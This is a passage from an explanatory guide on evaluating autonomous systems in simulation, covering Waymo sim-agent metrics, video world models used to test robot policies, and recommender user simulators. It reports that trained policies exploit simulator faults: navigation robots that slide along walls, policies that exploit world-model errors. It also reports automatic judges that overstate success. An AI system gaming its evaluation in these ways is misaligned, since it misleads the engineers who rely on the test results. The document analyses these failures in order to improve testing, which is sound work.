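That contest is the main public test of simulated agents. For each scenario, entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded traffic, and must produce 32 joint futures, each 8 seconds long in steps of a tenth of a second. The test set has 44,920 scenarios, each with up to 128 road users. Entrants submit the finished paths but not the software that produced them.

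Each scenario has only one recorded future, so the organisers can't compare two full distributions of behaviour. They ask how probable the recorded behaviour would be if the simulator were right. For each road user and each measure, such as speed, they make a histogram of the simulated values and look up the share $p(x_t)$ in the bin that holds the recorded value $x_t$. They then average over the $n$ time steps with valid data:

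$$m=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t)\right).$$

Suppose a quarter of a car's simulated speeds are between 8 and 9 m/s and half are between 9 and 10. If the real car spent half its time in each band, the result for speed is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.5}\approx0.35$. The realism score is a weighted average over all the measures and scenarios. In the 2023 rules, collisions and road departures each had twice the weight of any of the other seven measures.

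The histogram doesn't record when a value occurred, so a simulated car can slow down a second later than the real one without lowering its score much. For the same reason, even 32 exact copies of the recording scored only 0.722 in 2023. Montali and colleagues treat that as a practical upper limit. The best entry they list scored 0.645, and agents that kept a constant speed and heading scored 0.287.

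Newer scores exceed that ceiling because the metrics have changed. For example, the 2025 version described in Waymo's *Sim Agents* adds a measure of red-light violations. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for the rule-based traffic simulator SUMO under the 2024 version.

*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists several results on the 2025 metrics, and *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) adds a model called CNeVA and two simpler baselines:

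| Agents | Realism score, 2025 metrics |
|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | 0.399 |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.699 |
| CNeVA | 0.715 |
| SimFormer | 0.782 |
| UniMM | 0.783 |
| RLFTSim | 0.784 |
| CLSFT, also called CATK | 0.785 |

The highest score found is 0.786, for the model SMART-R1, but it comes from a third-party tracker, Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*. Waymo's *Challenges* confirms that there is no formal contest in 2026, though the leaderboards remain open. The leading models' scores are now so close that their ranking is little help to a safety team choosing between them.

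### What the realism score misses

The score averages over mostly ordinary traffic, so absurd behavior in one scenario barely changes it, even though a safety test may depend on that scenario. If an agent gets zero for one scenario out of 1,000, its overall score falls by less than 0.001.

Montali and colleagues acknowledge that Waymo's data contain few close calls. Several entrants also designed their methods to avoid or discard futures with collisions. Discarding those futures afterwards can remove crashes that the automated car caused, which makes the car look safer than it is.

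Entrants also control the automated car. The rules require a separate policy for it, but that policy can come from the same model as the rest of the traffic, in which case the agents never meet a car that drives in an unfamiliar way. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to such a car. It uses a planner to generate paths for the automated car that differ from the recorded drive, such as a different turn or a sudden stop, and keeps 2,636 scenarios where the other road users need to react and could reasonably do so. When the other vehicles replayed their recordings, at least one hit the automated car in 83% of the scenarios.

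The table gives the average number of agents per scenario that hit the automated car and were at fault:

| Agents | Same model also drives the automated car | Automated car follows the altered path |
|---|---|---|
| CTG | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| MTR | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| SMART | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| TrajTok | 0.010 | 0.141 |
| CATK | 0.010 | 0.143 |

Agents from TrajTok, which won Waymo's 2025 contest, hit the automated car 14 times as often when the car followed the altered path. Part of that increase comes from the altered paths, which create conflicts the model would have avoided if it had been driving every car. The automated car also can't swerve or brake to avoid a collision. CATK fits recordings slightly better than SMART but reacts no better, so improving an agent's realism score won't necessarily improve its reactions.

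Zhang and colleagues didn't put human drivers in the same situations, so the right number of collisions is unclear. A test team could still learn a lot from the individual runs. An agent that drives into a car that has been stationary for three seconds is faulty, but one that hits a car cutting in half a second ahead may be realistic.

If people learn that driverless cars always stop, they may cut in or step out in front of them more often, and a network trained on older recordings has no examples of this.

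### Traffic for a whole city

In an eight-second test, the simulator can start with the recorded road users and ignore anyone who would have arrived later. On a longer trip, the test car soon leaves them all behind. *SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo model that also adds and removes road users and controls the traffic lights. The model trained on 9.1-second clips and then ran for a minute on maps extending a kilometre around the recorded route.

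SceneDiffuser++ fills in a table with a row for each road user and a column for each moment. Each cell holds the road user's position, heading, size and type, and a value for whether it is present. The model starts from random numbers and gradually refines the whole table. At each step, it multiplies the other values by the predicted presence. This shrinks the values towards zero when a road user's presence is uncertain, which keeps the road user from flickering in and out. A similar table describes the traffic lights.

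The previous version, SceneDiffuser, couldn't let anyone leave. To keep every vehicle near the test car, it brought the whole street to a standstill.

No recording exists of the simulated trips, so Tan and colleagues compared simulated and recorded traffic on overall statistics, such as how many road users enter the scene and how fast they drive. Their measure of difference is 0 when the two distributions are the same. With the IDM driving the test car, the average difference was 0.29 for SceneDiffuser++ traffic and 0.48 for IDM traffic.

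However, SceneDiffuser++ traffic produced less realistic collision rates than IDM traffic with all three planners that drove the test car. By default, SceneDiffuser++ plans four seconds of traffic at a time and can insert a vehicle directly in the test car's path. When SceneDiffuser++ also drove the test car, replanning every second reduced the difference between simulated and recorded collision rates from 0.42 to 0.31 but made the number of road users less realistic. The number of road users also drifted further from the recordings as trips grew from 30 seconds to five minutes.

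For now, the model looks more useful for measuring journey times or checking whether a car gets stuck than for estimating crashes. Training on nine-second clips may limit even these uses, because the clips are too short to show a driver losing patience after a minute behind a hesitant robotaxi.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

A car's motion over the next second is fairly predictable, because at 12 m/s it needs about 10 metres to stop even when it brakes at 7 m/s², whereas a pedestrian can stop or turn round within a step. Two pedestrians with identical recent paths may act differently at the kerb, one stopping because they have seen the car and the other walking on while looking at a phone. The agent model has to produce both outcomes in realistic proportions, because a model that always predicts the average might put the pedestrian halfway into the lane.

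Cyclists are as exposed as pedestrians but move much faster. They ride between lanes, pass queues on either side and may swerve around a drain cover. The IDM can represent a cyclist who stays in line behind a car, but it cannot produce the swerve.

Public benchmarks give less information about pedestrians and cyclists than about cars. Waymo's benchmark requires entrants to simulate all three, but its measures for time to collision and red-light violations cover only vehicles. The headline score combines the three groups, so good results for cars can offset poor ones for cyclists. A team that wants to test crossings should score each group separately and compare how often simulated pedestrians and people recorded at similar crossings hesitate, turn back or cross against the light.

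### Check whether the verdict depends on the agents

The most direct check is to repeat the test and change only the agents. The team keeps the same driving software and starting positions and runs every scenario with log replay, with an IDM limited to realistic braking, and with at least one learned model. It should also vary the IDM's settings, such as reaction time and headway, because the test's verdict can change if drivers react in 1.5 seconds instead of 1.

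Suppose a team runs the same 1,000 merge scenarios with IDM agents and then with learned agents. The car crashes in 12 scenarios with the IDM agents and in 31 with the learned agents, and 9 scenarios are in both counts. If the team's limit is a 2% crash rate, the car passes with the IDM agents and fails with the learned ones. Averaging the two rates would hide this difference. The outcomes differ in 25 scenarios, 3 where the car crashed only with the IDM agents and 22 where it crashed only with the learned agents, and a person can watch all 25 in an afternoon.

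For each disputed run, the reviewer can work out how hard the other driver needed to brake, after a normal reaction time, to avoid a crash. If 2 m/s² would have been enough and the learned agent never slowed down, the crash is probably a false alarm. If the IDM agent avoided a crash by braking at 12 m/s², the clean run gives false confidence. If most of the disputed runs have the same cause, the team can correct the agent and repeat the test. Otherwise it should report both rates.

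Agreement between the agents is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. Two networks trained on the same recordings may both fail to simulate a driver running a red light, so the set should include other kinds of agent, such as ones trained by self-play or ones that search for ways to make the car fail. The team can also check the agents by replaying the human driver's recorded drive among them. If the agents keep hitting a car that had no trouble on the real road, the problem is in the agents.

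## Simulate a robot's workspace

A robot arm has to touch things to do its job, so its simulator must compute what happens during and after contact, whereas a driving test usually ends if the car touches another road user. Simulating contact is difficult, but testing on a real robot is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 100 hours of human work for 2,500 real trials of one robot policy, or about two and a half minutes per trial, mostly spent putting objects back and watching the arm.

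### Why contact is hard to compute

Suppose a gripper holds a 300-gram cup between two fingers, and each finger presses with a force $N$ of 4 newtons. Friction at each finger can support at most $\mu N$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. If the arm accelerates upwards at $a$, the cup stays in the gripper only if

$$2\mu N \ge m(g+a).$$

Holding the cup in place takes 2.9 newtons of friction, so the friction coefficient $\mu$ must be at least 0.37. Lifting it with an acceleration of 2 m/s² takes 3.5 newtons and a $\mu$ of at least 0.44. If the real value is 0.40 and the simulator uses 0.45, neither the real cup nor the simulated one slips in a slow lift, but only the real cup slips at 2 m/s².

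Contact also switches on and off abruptly. If $\phi$ is the gap between a finger and the cup and $f$ is the force between them, then

$$\phi\ge 0,\qquad f\ge 0,\qquad \phi f=0.$$

Two objects exert a contact force on each other only when there is no gap between them. A robot finger that stops one millimetre short of a cup exerts no force on it, so a tiny position error can decide whether the robot picks up the cup.

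Timing errors cause position errors. If the hand moves at 20 cm/s and the gripper closes 50 milliseconds late, the hand travels an extra centimetre. That may be enough to knock a mug's handle instead of grasping it, and the policy then has to deal with a mug lying on its side.

Soft objects are also difficult to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a towel simulated as a 50 by 50 grid of points needs 7,500 for its shape alone. The towel can also fold over and touch itself. Ropes, sponges and food cause similar trouble.

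### Testing in a physics engine

A *physics engine* is a program that computes motion from forces. Many robotics researchers use one called MuJoCo. In each short time step, the engine finds which surfaces touch, calculates the forces between them, and updates every object's speed and position. A renderer then draws the camera images, as in a driving simulator. The engine often takes dozens of steps for each decision the policy makes.

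Many engines treat a contact as a very stiff spring, which lets objects sink into each other slightly. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the 300-gram cup sinks 0.3 millimetres into the table. A spring 100 times stiffer would make that depth negligible, but a simple integration method would then need time steps about ten times shorter to stay stable. The choice of stiffness matters little for a cup on a table, but much more for a peg that fits its hole with a tenth of a millimetre to spare.

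To match the engine to a real robot, engineers first measure the objects and cameras. They then send the same commands to both arms and look for the settings $\theta$, such as joint stiffness, damping and delay, that bring the simulated motion closest to the real one:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \sum_t \big\lVert x^{\mathrm{sim}}_t(\theta)-x^{\mathrm{real}}_t\big\rVert^2.$$

This process is called *system identification*. It can find only what the recorded motion reveals. If the cup never slipped, any value of $\mu$ high enough to hold it would fit the recording. Engineers can measure $\mu$ directly by tilting a board covered in the finger material until the cup starts to slide. The tangent of the board's angle at that point is $\mu$, so an angle of 22° gives a $\mu$ of 0.40. For properties that nobody can measure well, engineers can repeat the simulation test over a range of plausible values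 and see whether the result changes.

### When robots learned to slide along walls

A policy trained in simulation can also learn to exploit the simulator's faults. Kadian, Truong and colleagues found an early example in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020). They scanned a laboratory to make a virtual copy, then ran nine navigation policies in both. In the simulator, a robot that hit a wall at an angle slid along it, whereas a real robot generally stops. The policies had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts through spaces that a real robot couldn't pass.

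The correlation between success in simulation and success in the laboratory was only 0.18, but it rose to 0.844 after Kadian and colleagues adjusted the simulator's settings. With nine policies, the 95% interval around the second figure runs from about 0.4 to 0.97, so the improvement is less certain than it looks. Whatever the exact correlation, better pictures would not have stopped the sliding exploit.

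### SIMPLER and the cost of a wrong ranking

Li, Hsu, Gu and colleagues applied the same kind of comparison to robot arms in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced a set of test environments called SIMPLER. They tuned the simulated arms' controllers to follow recorded movements. To make the images more realistic, they put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated arm and objects, and matched the surface textures to the real ones. Using a photograph takes much less work than building a complete copy of the room, and it works as long as the camera stays where the photograph was taken.

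They also introduced *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which measures how much real performance a team could lose by trusting the simulator's ranking. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $S_i$ its simulated success rate. If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. If the order is right, the violation is zero:

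$$V_{ij}=|R_i-R_j|\;\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\ne(R_i<R_j)\big],\qquad \mathrm{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j V_{ij}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For example, two simulators might score three policies as follows:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 30% |

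Simulator 1 ranks A and B in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 0.10. The largest violations for A, B and C are 0.10, 0.10 and 0, so the MMRV, which is their mean, is 0.067. Simulator 2 reverses B and C, which differ by 0.40, so its MMRV is 0.267. Each simulator gets one pair wrong and has a rank correlation of 0.5, but the second mistake could hurt a team far more.

Like rank correlation, MMRV doesn't measure how far the simulated scores are from the real ones. A simulator that gave A, B and C success rates of 40, 30 and 10% would have a perfect MMRV of zero.

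### Testing inside a generated video

Physics engines need a model of every object in the scene, and someone has to build each one. A learned video world model can start from a photograph instead. It works on the same principle as the models that generate the driving scenes described earlier, but it predicts what happens to objects such as cups and towels.

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, describe a complete test of this kind. Their world model learned from DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings. One test runs as follows:

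1. The test starts with the first images from a real robot trial. Two come from fixed cameras and one from a camera on the robot's wrist.
2. The policy receives the images, the joint angles and an instruction such as "put the cup in the rack". It returns a short series of joint speeds and gripper commands.
3. Ordinary software adds up those speeds to find the new joint angles, and from them works out where the hand would be.
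4. The world model receives the recent images and the hand's movement, and generates the next few frames.
5. The policy receives the newest generated images and the calculated joint angles, and chooses its next movement. The cycle repeats until the video is 30 seconds long.
6. A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and answers in text, scores the video from 0 to 5. A person could also do this.

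The world model never receives the robot's instruction. This is a sensible precaution, because a model given the instruction "pick up the cup" might be more likely to generate a video in which the robot picks it up.

In the third step, the software calculates the joint angles from the commands alone, so it doesn't account for anything blocking the arm. If the policy drives the hand into the table, a real arm would stop or push back, but the calculated hand carries on through the surface, and the world model then has to draw an impossible position.

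As with driving, the generated images get worse as errors accumulate. Training the model on its own output reduces this, but Jeon and colleagues found that it also teaches the model to rely less on the action. Once the generated scene has drifted, the recorded action no longer fits it. If the generated cup is 3 centimetres too far left, the recorded grasp should miss, but the training video still shows the cup rising. During training, they therefore mix in real frames and let the model correct its own output by only one small step.

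### How well the results agree with reality

Several recent studies compared scores from generated videos with results from real robots. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025) adapted Veo, the company's video generator, to follow the actions of a two-armed robot. The researchers checked its predictions for eight versions of their Gemini Robotics policy against more than 1,600 real trials on five tasks. They also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. They report that the system could predict which policies would do better in both ordinary and altered scenes.

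*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, March 2026) presents a much smaller model that runs at 15 frames a second on one consumer graphics card. For each task, one person spent about six hours recording the robot as it played with the objects. The tasks include threading a rope through clips and sweeping a pile of small pieces into a tray, both of which would be hard to build in a physics engine. The simulator's images are only 128 pixels on each side, and some tasks limit how the arms can move.

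In *PlayWorld*, also published in March, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) made the most demanding comparison. They trained 18 policies on human demonstrations that varied in number and quality, so that the policies would fail in different ways. The tasks involved a bowl and small objects, two blocks, and a towel.

Jeon and colleagues' study followed in July. It tested eight publicly available policies from RoboArena, a benchmark that runs policies on real robots in many places, using the same starting images. The 4,186 simulated trials took about 100 hours on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre processor, or about 86 seconds each. Nobody had to reset the table between trials.

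*DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) used the physics simulator RoboTwin 2.0 as the reference instead of a real robot. Its test was also open-loop. The world model received complete action sequences that four policies had already produced, so the policies never had to respond to the images it generated.

| Study | Reference | What it compared | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Real robot | 8 versions of a policy, 5 tasks | Predicted which policies did better |
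| Wang and colleagues | Real robot | Checkpoints of 4 kinds of policy, 4 tasks, 20 starting positions each | Strong positive correlation; simulated scores slightly high in 3 tasks |
| Yin and colleagues | Real robot | 18 policies, each with 20 real and 50 simulated trials | Pearson 0.88 |
| Jeon and colleagues | Real robots | 8 policies, 4,186 simulated trials | Pearson 0.989, rank 0.970 |
| Li and colleagues | Physics simulator | 4 policies in 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty, 240 action sequences | Rank 0.937 |

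These correlations can't be used to rank the simulators, because the policies, tasks and scores all differ. The last result also doesn't show how well the model predicts results on a real robot, since RoboTwin 2.0 could simulate friction or contact inaccurately in the ways described above.

Wang and colleagues drew their 20 starting positions from the same distribution as the simulator's training data. That is reasonable for a team testing a robot at one familiar table, but it gives little evidence about a new kitchen.

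### Few policies, far apart

A high correlation is easier to achieve when the policies differ greatly in ability. Suppose six policies succeed in 10, 12, 14, 70, 72 and 74% of real trials, and in 14, 12, 10, 74, 72 and 70% of simulated ones. The simulator has reversed the order within each group of three, but the Pearson correlation is still 0.994. The simulator separates the good policies from the bad ones, but using it to choose among the good ones is worse than choosing at random. The lower rank correlation, 0.54, is a partial sign of this problem.

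Public benchmarks often include both weak and strong policies. Agreement matters most among the best policies, as it does for the driving planners on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, but a correlation among only three or four policies would mean very little.

The small number of policies matters less for Jeon and colleagues' main result. They found a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies, and if those policies were a random sample from a wider group, the 95% interval would run from about 0.94 to 0.998. But that correlation uses their 0-to-5 score, which gives credit for partial progress. When they counted only successes, the correlation fell to 0.90, with an interval from about 0.54 to 0.98.

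Partial credit makes sense because objects in the generated videos sometimes fall apart when the robot touches them, and counting only successes would penalize the policy for that. The scale therefore gives 3 points if the world model fails just as the robot makes contact, and 4 if it fails later in the manipulation. The scores are useful for ranking but less useful for estimating how often the robot will put the cup in the rack, because the trials with the most uncertain endings are scored on what happened before the ending.

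Real trials are uncertain too. A policy with a true success rate of 60% will often score anywhere from 40 to 80% in 20 trials. This noise tends to lower the measured correlation, so the correlation of 0.88 that Yin and colleagues report may understate how well their simulator works. If the 18 policies count as independent, the confidence interval for that correlation is about 0.69 to 0.95.

### Imagined success

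The most worrying error is a generated video in which the gripper misses the cup and the cup rises anyway. Yin and colleagues call this "hallucinated success" and found that it was the most common failure in world models trained on human-collected data. This happens because people who record demonstrations usually complete the task, so in nearly every training video where a gripper closes near a cup, the cup rises.

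Let $R$ be a policy's real success rate and $h$ the share of its failures that the world model turns into successes. If the model makes no other errors, the simulated success rate is

$$S=R+h(1-R).$$

If $h$ is 0.25 for every policy, a real success rate of 40% becomes 55% in simulation, and one of 80% becomes 85%. The simulated and real scores still lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1. A team could correct this overestimate by combining the simulated trials with some real ones.

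But $h$ probably depends on how a policy fails. Suppose policy A succeeds half the time, and its failures are near misses that look almost like good grasps. The model turns 60% of those failures into successes, so A scores 80%. Policy B succeeds 60% of the time, but when it fails, it reaches for the wrong object. The model turns only 10% of its failures into successes, so B scores 64%, 16 points below A, even though B is the better policy.

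Li and colleagues measured the overestimate against their physics simulator. The line through the baseline's results was $S=0.919R+0.087$, so a policy that always failed would get a success rate of about 9%. The errors were clearest among the weakest policies, which had the most failures that could be misrepresented as successes.

A policy that trains inside the world model can learn to cause these errors, much as the navigation robots learned to slide along walls. When Yin and colleagues used trial and error to improve policies inside a model trained on demonstrations, the policies exploited the model's mistakes. This made training unstable, and real-world success rates fell in some cases. A team should therefore be wary of training and testing a policy in the same world model.

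### Teaching the world model about failure

Yin and colleagues addressed this by collecting failures. A vision-language model proposed tasks based on images of the table, such as pushing a block or folding the towel, and a general-purpose robot policy attempted them. The researchers deliberately varied the wording of the tasks because unusual instructions made the policy behave in more varied ways. Joint limits kept the arm in a safe area, and when an object drifted towards the edge, the system instructed the robot to bring it back. The robot could run unsupervised for up to eight hours.

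They then gave world models the opening frames and the actions from more than 500 real clips, and compared the generated video with what had happened. The table shows a measure of visual difference called LPIPS, for which lower is better:

| What happened in the clip | Trained on 6 h of demonstrations | 6 h of robot play | 30 h of robot play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
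| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Object slipped | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Object changed shape | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

With the same six hours of data, robot play barely changed the error on successful clips but reduced it by 18% on missed grasps. This supports the explanation that the demonstrations lacked failures. But variety alone wasn't enough, since world models trained on six hours of people playing freely with the objects predicted policy success least accurately, perhaps because people moved the arm in ways that no policy would.

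Robot play wears out hardware and works only with objects that can survive it. Li and colleagues avoid new recordings by shifting the end point of a successful recorded movement, so that the gripper should now miss the object or touch it differently. The world model generates several videos of the altered movement. No real video exists to compare them with, so a second network scores them for visible faults, such as a cup that floats or splits in two. This network learned from about 45,000 videos that people had labelled. The world model is then trained to produce videos with fewer faults. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method and also changes when the gripper opens and closes.

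In Li and colleagues' test on 160 altered movements, the share of videos with a faulty interaction fell from 48% to 6%. A competing model, GE-Sim 2.0, had a share of 7.5%, or two more videos. The success rates from Li and colleagues' model differed from the physics simulator's by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 13 for the baseline.

This method teaches the model to generate plausible outcomes, which may still be wrong. If a finger clips the rim of a cup, the cup might wobble and stay upright, or it might fall over. The scoring network would rate both videos as plausible, but only one matches what the real cup would do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when the camera's view is blocked, their method may also reward an interaction that looks right but is physically impossible.

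### Errors by the automatic judge

The score can be wrong even when the video is accurate. Jeon and colleagues checked about 100 videos by hand and found that their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored them about one point higher than people did on the 0-to-5 scale. It sometimes rated a video a success or near-success when nothing in the scene had moved.

The judge scores the two halves of each video separately, and the policy is given the higher score. This gives the judge two chances to report a false success. If it wrongly passed 10% of failed halves, independently, 19% of trials that fail in both halves would pass. And if the first half counts as a success, the judge never receives the second, so a robot that puts the cup in the rack after ten seconds and knocks it to the floor after twenty still gets full marks.

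The choice of judge and its instructions also affected the agreement with real robots. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the Pearson correlation fell from 0.989 to 0.944. When GPT-4o could use the wrist camera to decide whether the task had succeeded, the rank correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.862, because the wrist images contain more errors. The published setup uses the wrist camera only to spot faults in the video.

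Ma and colleagues studied such scores on a larger scale. They collected generated robot videos from more than 100 teams in a public contest, and people rated each complete trial from 0 to 3. (The paper's 324,000 "rollouts" are short segments, with 20 to 30 in a complete trial.) A general vision-language model's ratings of how realistically the robot and objects interacted had a slightly negative correlation with the human ratings (−0.11). The correlation was more negative (−0.45) for a measure of background stability, on which a video with no movement would score highly.

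Training a judge for the task helped. Ma and colleagues' trained judge gave the same rating as people for 88% of more than 5,000 videos, and a rating within one point for 99%. A judge that is one point out can still be wrong about whether the robot succeeded, because on their scale a 2 means that the video shows the correct outcome with flawed images, and a 1 means that it shows the wrong outcome with good images.

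### What the videos reveal about safety

Nearly all of these results concern whether a robot completes its task. Video doesn't directly measure force. A gripper that squeezes a glass with 5 newtons may look the same as one that squeezes it with 30 until the glass breaks, and the world model has probably been trained on very few videos of glasses breaking. Similarly, an arm that brushes a person's hand may look the same as one that presses against it.

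Google DeepMind's study used generated scenes to search for unsafe behaviour. As with Waymo's simulated elephant, a failure gives engineers something useful to investigate, and they can check it with a real robot and a dummy. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because the model generating the scenes may also show dangerous contacts as harmless.

Jeon and colleagues edited starting images to show places such as an operating theatre, a nuclear facility and a mine tunnel. The policies' simulated scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with their real scores on RoboArena, and the paper concludes that the method could support safe evaluation before robots go to such places. But the comparison included no real trials in a mine tunnel, so the result shows only that changing the background hardly changed the simulated ranking. If dust or poor light would change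 the real ranking there, a more accurate simulator would have produced a lower correlation.

A physics engine is the better starting point for questions about force, because it calculates the force at every contact and can stop a simulated arm when it hits a table. These calculations depend on the stiffness and friction values that engineers enter, so engineers need to check the results by pressing the real gripper against a force sensor before relying on them.

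## Simulate the users of a recommender system

A recommender acts on people, so testing it in simulation takes a model of how they respond rather than a physics engine. This model, called a *user simulator*, predicts what people pick from a page, how much they like it and whether they come back.

Recommenders are hard to test on recorded data because of a *feedback loop*. The recommender chooses what people see, and their clicks become the data it learns from next. If two equally good videos have 6 and 5 clicks, and the recommender always shows the one with more, that video soon has 600 clicks while the other still has 5. In the data, people then appear to strongly prefer the first. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, point out that a test on such data is also biased towards recommenders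 similar to the one that produced the data.

The loop may also change people's tastes. Someone who sees only cookery videos may grow fonder of cooking, or sick of it. The supply of items can change too. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (Buhayh, Canel and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews and similar studies in which creators prioritised what they thought the algorithm favoured over their own intentions.

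### What the logs can answer without a simulator

If the live recommender picks items partly at random and records the probability of each pick, a team can estimate from the logs how a different recommender would have done. This is *off-policy evaluation*, and its basic method is inverse propensity weighting. For each of $n$ impressions, let $x_i$ be the user and the context, $a_i$ the item shown and $r_i$ the response, such as 1 for a click. If the old recommender showed that item with probability $\mu(a_i\mid x_i)$ and the new one would show it with probability $\pi(a_i\mid x_i)$, the estimate is

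$$\widehat{V}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i.$$

Suppose the log has 1,000 impressions. The old recommender showed item B with probability 0.1, so B appeared 100 times and got 8 clicks. For a new recommender that always shows B, those 100 impressions each have a weight of $1/0.1=10$ and the rest have a weight of zero. The estimated click rate is $10\times8/1000$, or 8%. Since only 100 impressions count, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 15%.

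In that example, the answer is B's click rate. The weights matter when the old recommender showed B to some people more often than others. Suppose half the impressions went to fans of the genre, who got B with probability 0.16, and half to everyone else, who got it with probability 0.04. Fans saw B 80 times and clicked 12 times, while the others saw it 20 times and clicked once. B's plain click rate is 13%, but the weighted estimate is $(12/0.16+1/0.04)/1000$, or 10%. One more click from the non-fans would raise the estimate to 12.5%, so the estimate is unstable when a group rarely saw B.

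The method can't evaluate an item that the old recommender never showed. It also needs far more data to evaluate a sequence of recommendations, because the probabilities of the individual recommendations multiply. If each visit has a 10% chance of showing B, only one user in 100,000 sees it on five visits in a row.

The 8% estimate also assumes that people respond to the fiftieth showing of B as they did to the first. If the click rate starts at 8% and interest falls by 2% with each exposure, the average over 50 exposures is

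$$8\%\times\frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=0}^{49}0.98^k=8\%\times\frac{1-0.98^{50}}{50\times0.02}\approx5.1\%.$$

An item C with a steady click rate of 6% would therefore lose to B in the log-based comparison but beat it over 50 exposures. Finding this out requires a model of how people change over time or a long live trial. *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) gives the same reason for building a simulator, which is that recorded datasets often can't supply the what-if predictions that a long horizon requires.

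### The parts of a user simulator

| Part | What it decides | A simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Who uses the service | Draw each person's tastes from a distribution |
| Choice | What a person picks from the page | Better items and higher positions get more clicks |
| Satisfaction | How much the person enjoys the pick | Match between the item and the person's tastes |
| Change of taste | How the pick affects later choices | Liking grows with exposure; boredom follows repetition |
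| Leaving | Whether the person comes back | Leave when recent satisfaction falls below a threshold |
| Item supply | What there is to recommend | Add new items at each step; producers respond to clicks |

RecSim, a simulation platform that Google researchers introduced in 2019, has separate models for users, items and choices. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a user model that samples users with some features that the recommender can observe and others that it can't. The item model samples items in the same way, and the choice model determines how a user responds to the items offered. According to the paper, the user and item models are too simple, and accurate distributions to sample from are hard to choose without enough data.

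A common rule for the choice is the softmax. If item $i$ has value $u_i$ to the person, the probability of picking it from the page $S$ is

$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{u_j}}.$$

With values of 2, 1 and 0, the person picks the three items 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, give explicit rules for changing tastes. Let $\pi_t(u,k)$ be how much user $u$ likes topic $k$ at time $t$ (here $\pi$ is a preference, not a policy). When the user gets an item on topic $k$, one of $K$ topics,

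$$\pi_{t+1}(u,k)=\pi_t(u,k)+a,\qquad \pi_{t+1}(u,k')=\pi_t(u,k')-\frac{a}{K-1}\quad\text{for }k'\neq k,$$

with limits that keep the values within range. Boredom is a separate rule. If the user has seen the topic at least $\tau$ times in the last $m$ steps, the rating drops by a fixed penalty $\lambda$. The same person can therefore come to like cookery more in the long run while being tired of it today.

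To model when users leave, Buhayh and colleagues keep a running average of each simulated user's satisfaction, giving the old average a weight of two-thirds and the newest page one-third. When the average falls below 0.2, the user considers switching to another recommender. For example, two pages worth 0.10 each would lower a user's average from 0.30 to 0.23 and then to 0.19, so the user would consider switching after the second page.

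RecSim NG, the successor to RecSim, also models the people and companies that supply the items. It is *differentiable*, which means that software can calculate how a small change in a setting, such as how quickly users get bored, would change the result. This makes it easier to fit the settings to data.

### Populations and catalogues as scenarios

The scenario for a recommender is a population of users and a catalogue of items. Buhayh and colleagues built theirs from three public datasets. In each dataset, they chose a genre for which supply and demand were badly matched. They defined niche consumers as the people who rated that genre highest. In MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the genre was romance, and 329 of 47,899 people were niche consumers. In the Goodreads book data, 523 of 7,723 people were.

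Averages hide what happens to such small groups. If a new recommender halved the satisfaction of the romance fans and left everyone else's unchanged, average satisfaction for MovieLens would fall by only about 0.3%. A team should report results for each group separately and also simulate populations in which the small groups are larger than usual.

The catalogue needs similar variety. A team could simulate a month with few new releases, or the arrival of many poor imitations of a popular video. Simulating new users with no viewing history is also useful. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) uses simulated users to evaluate ways of asking people about their preferences.

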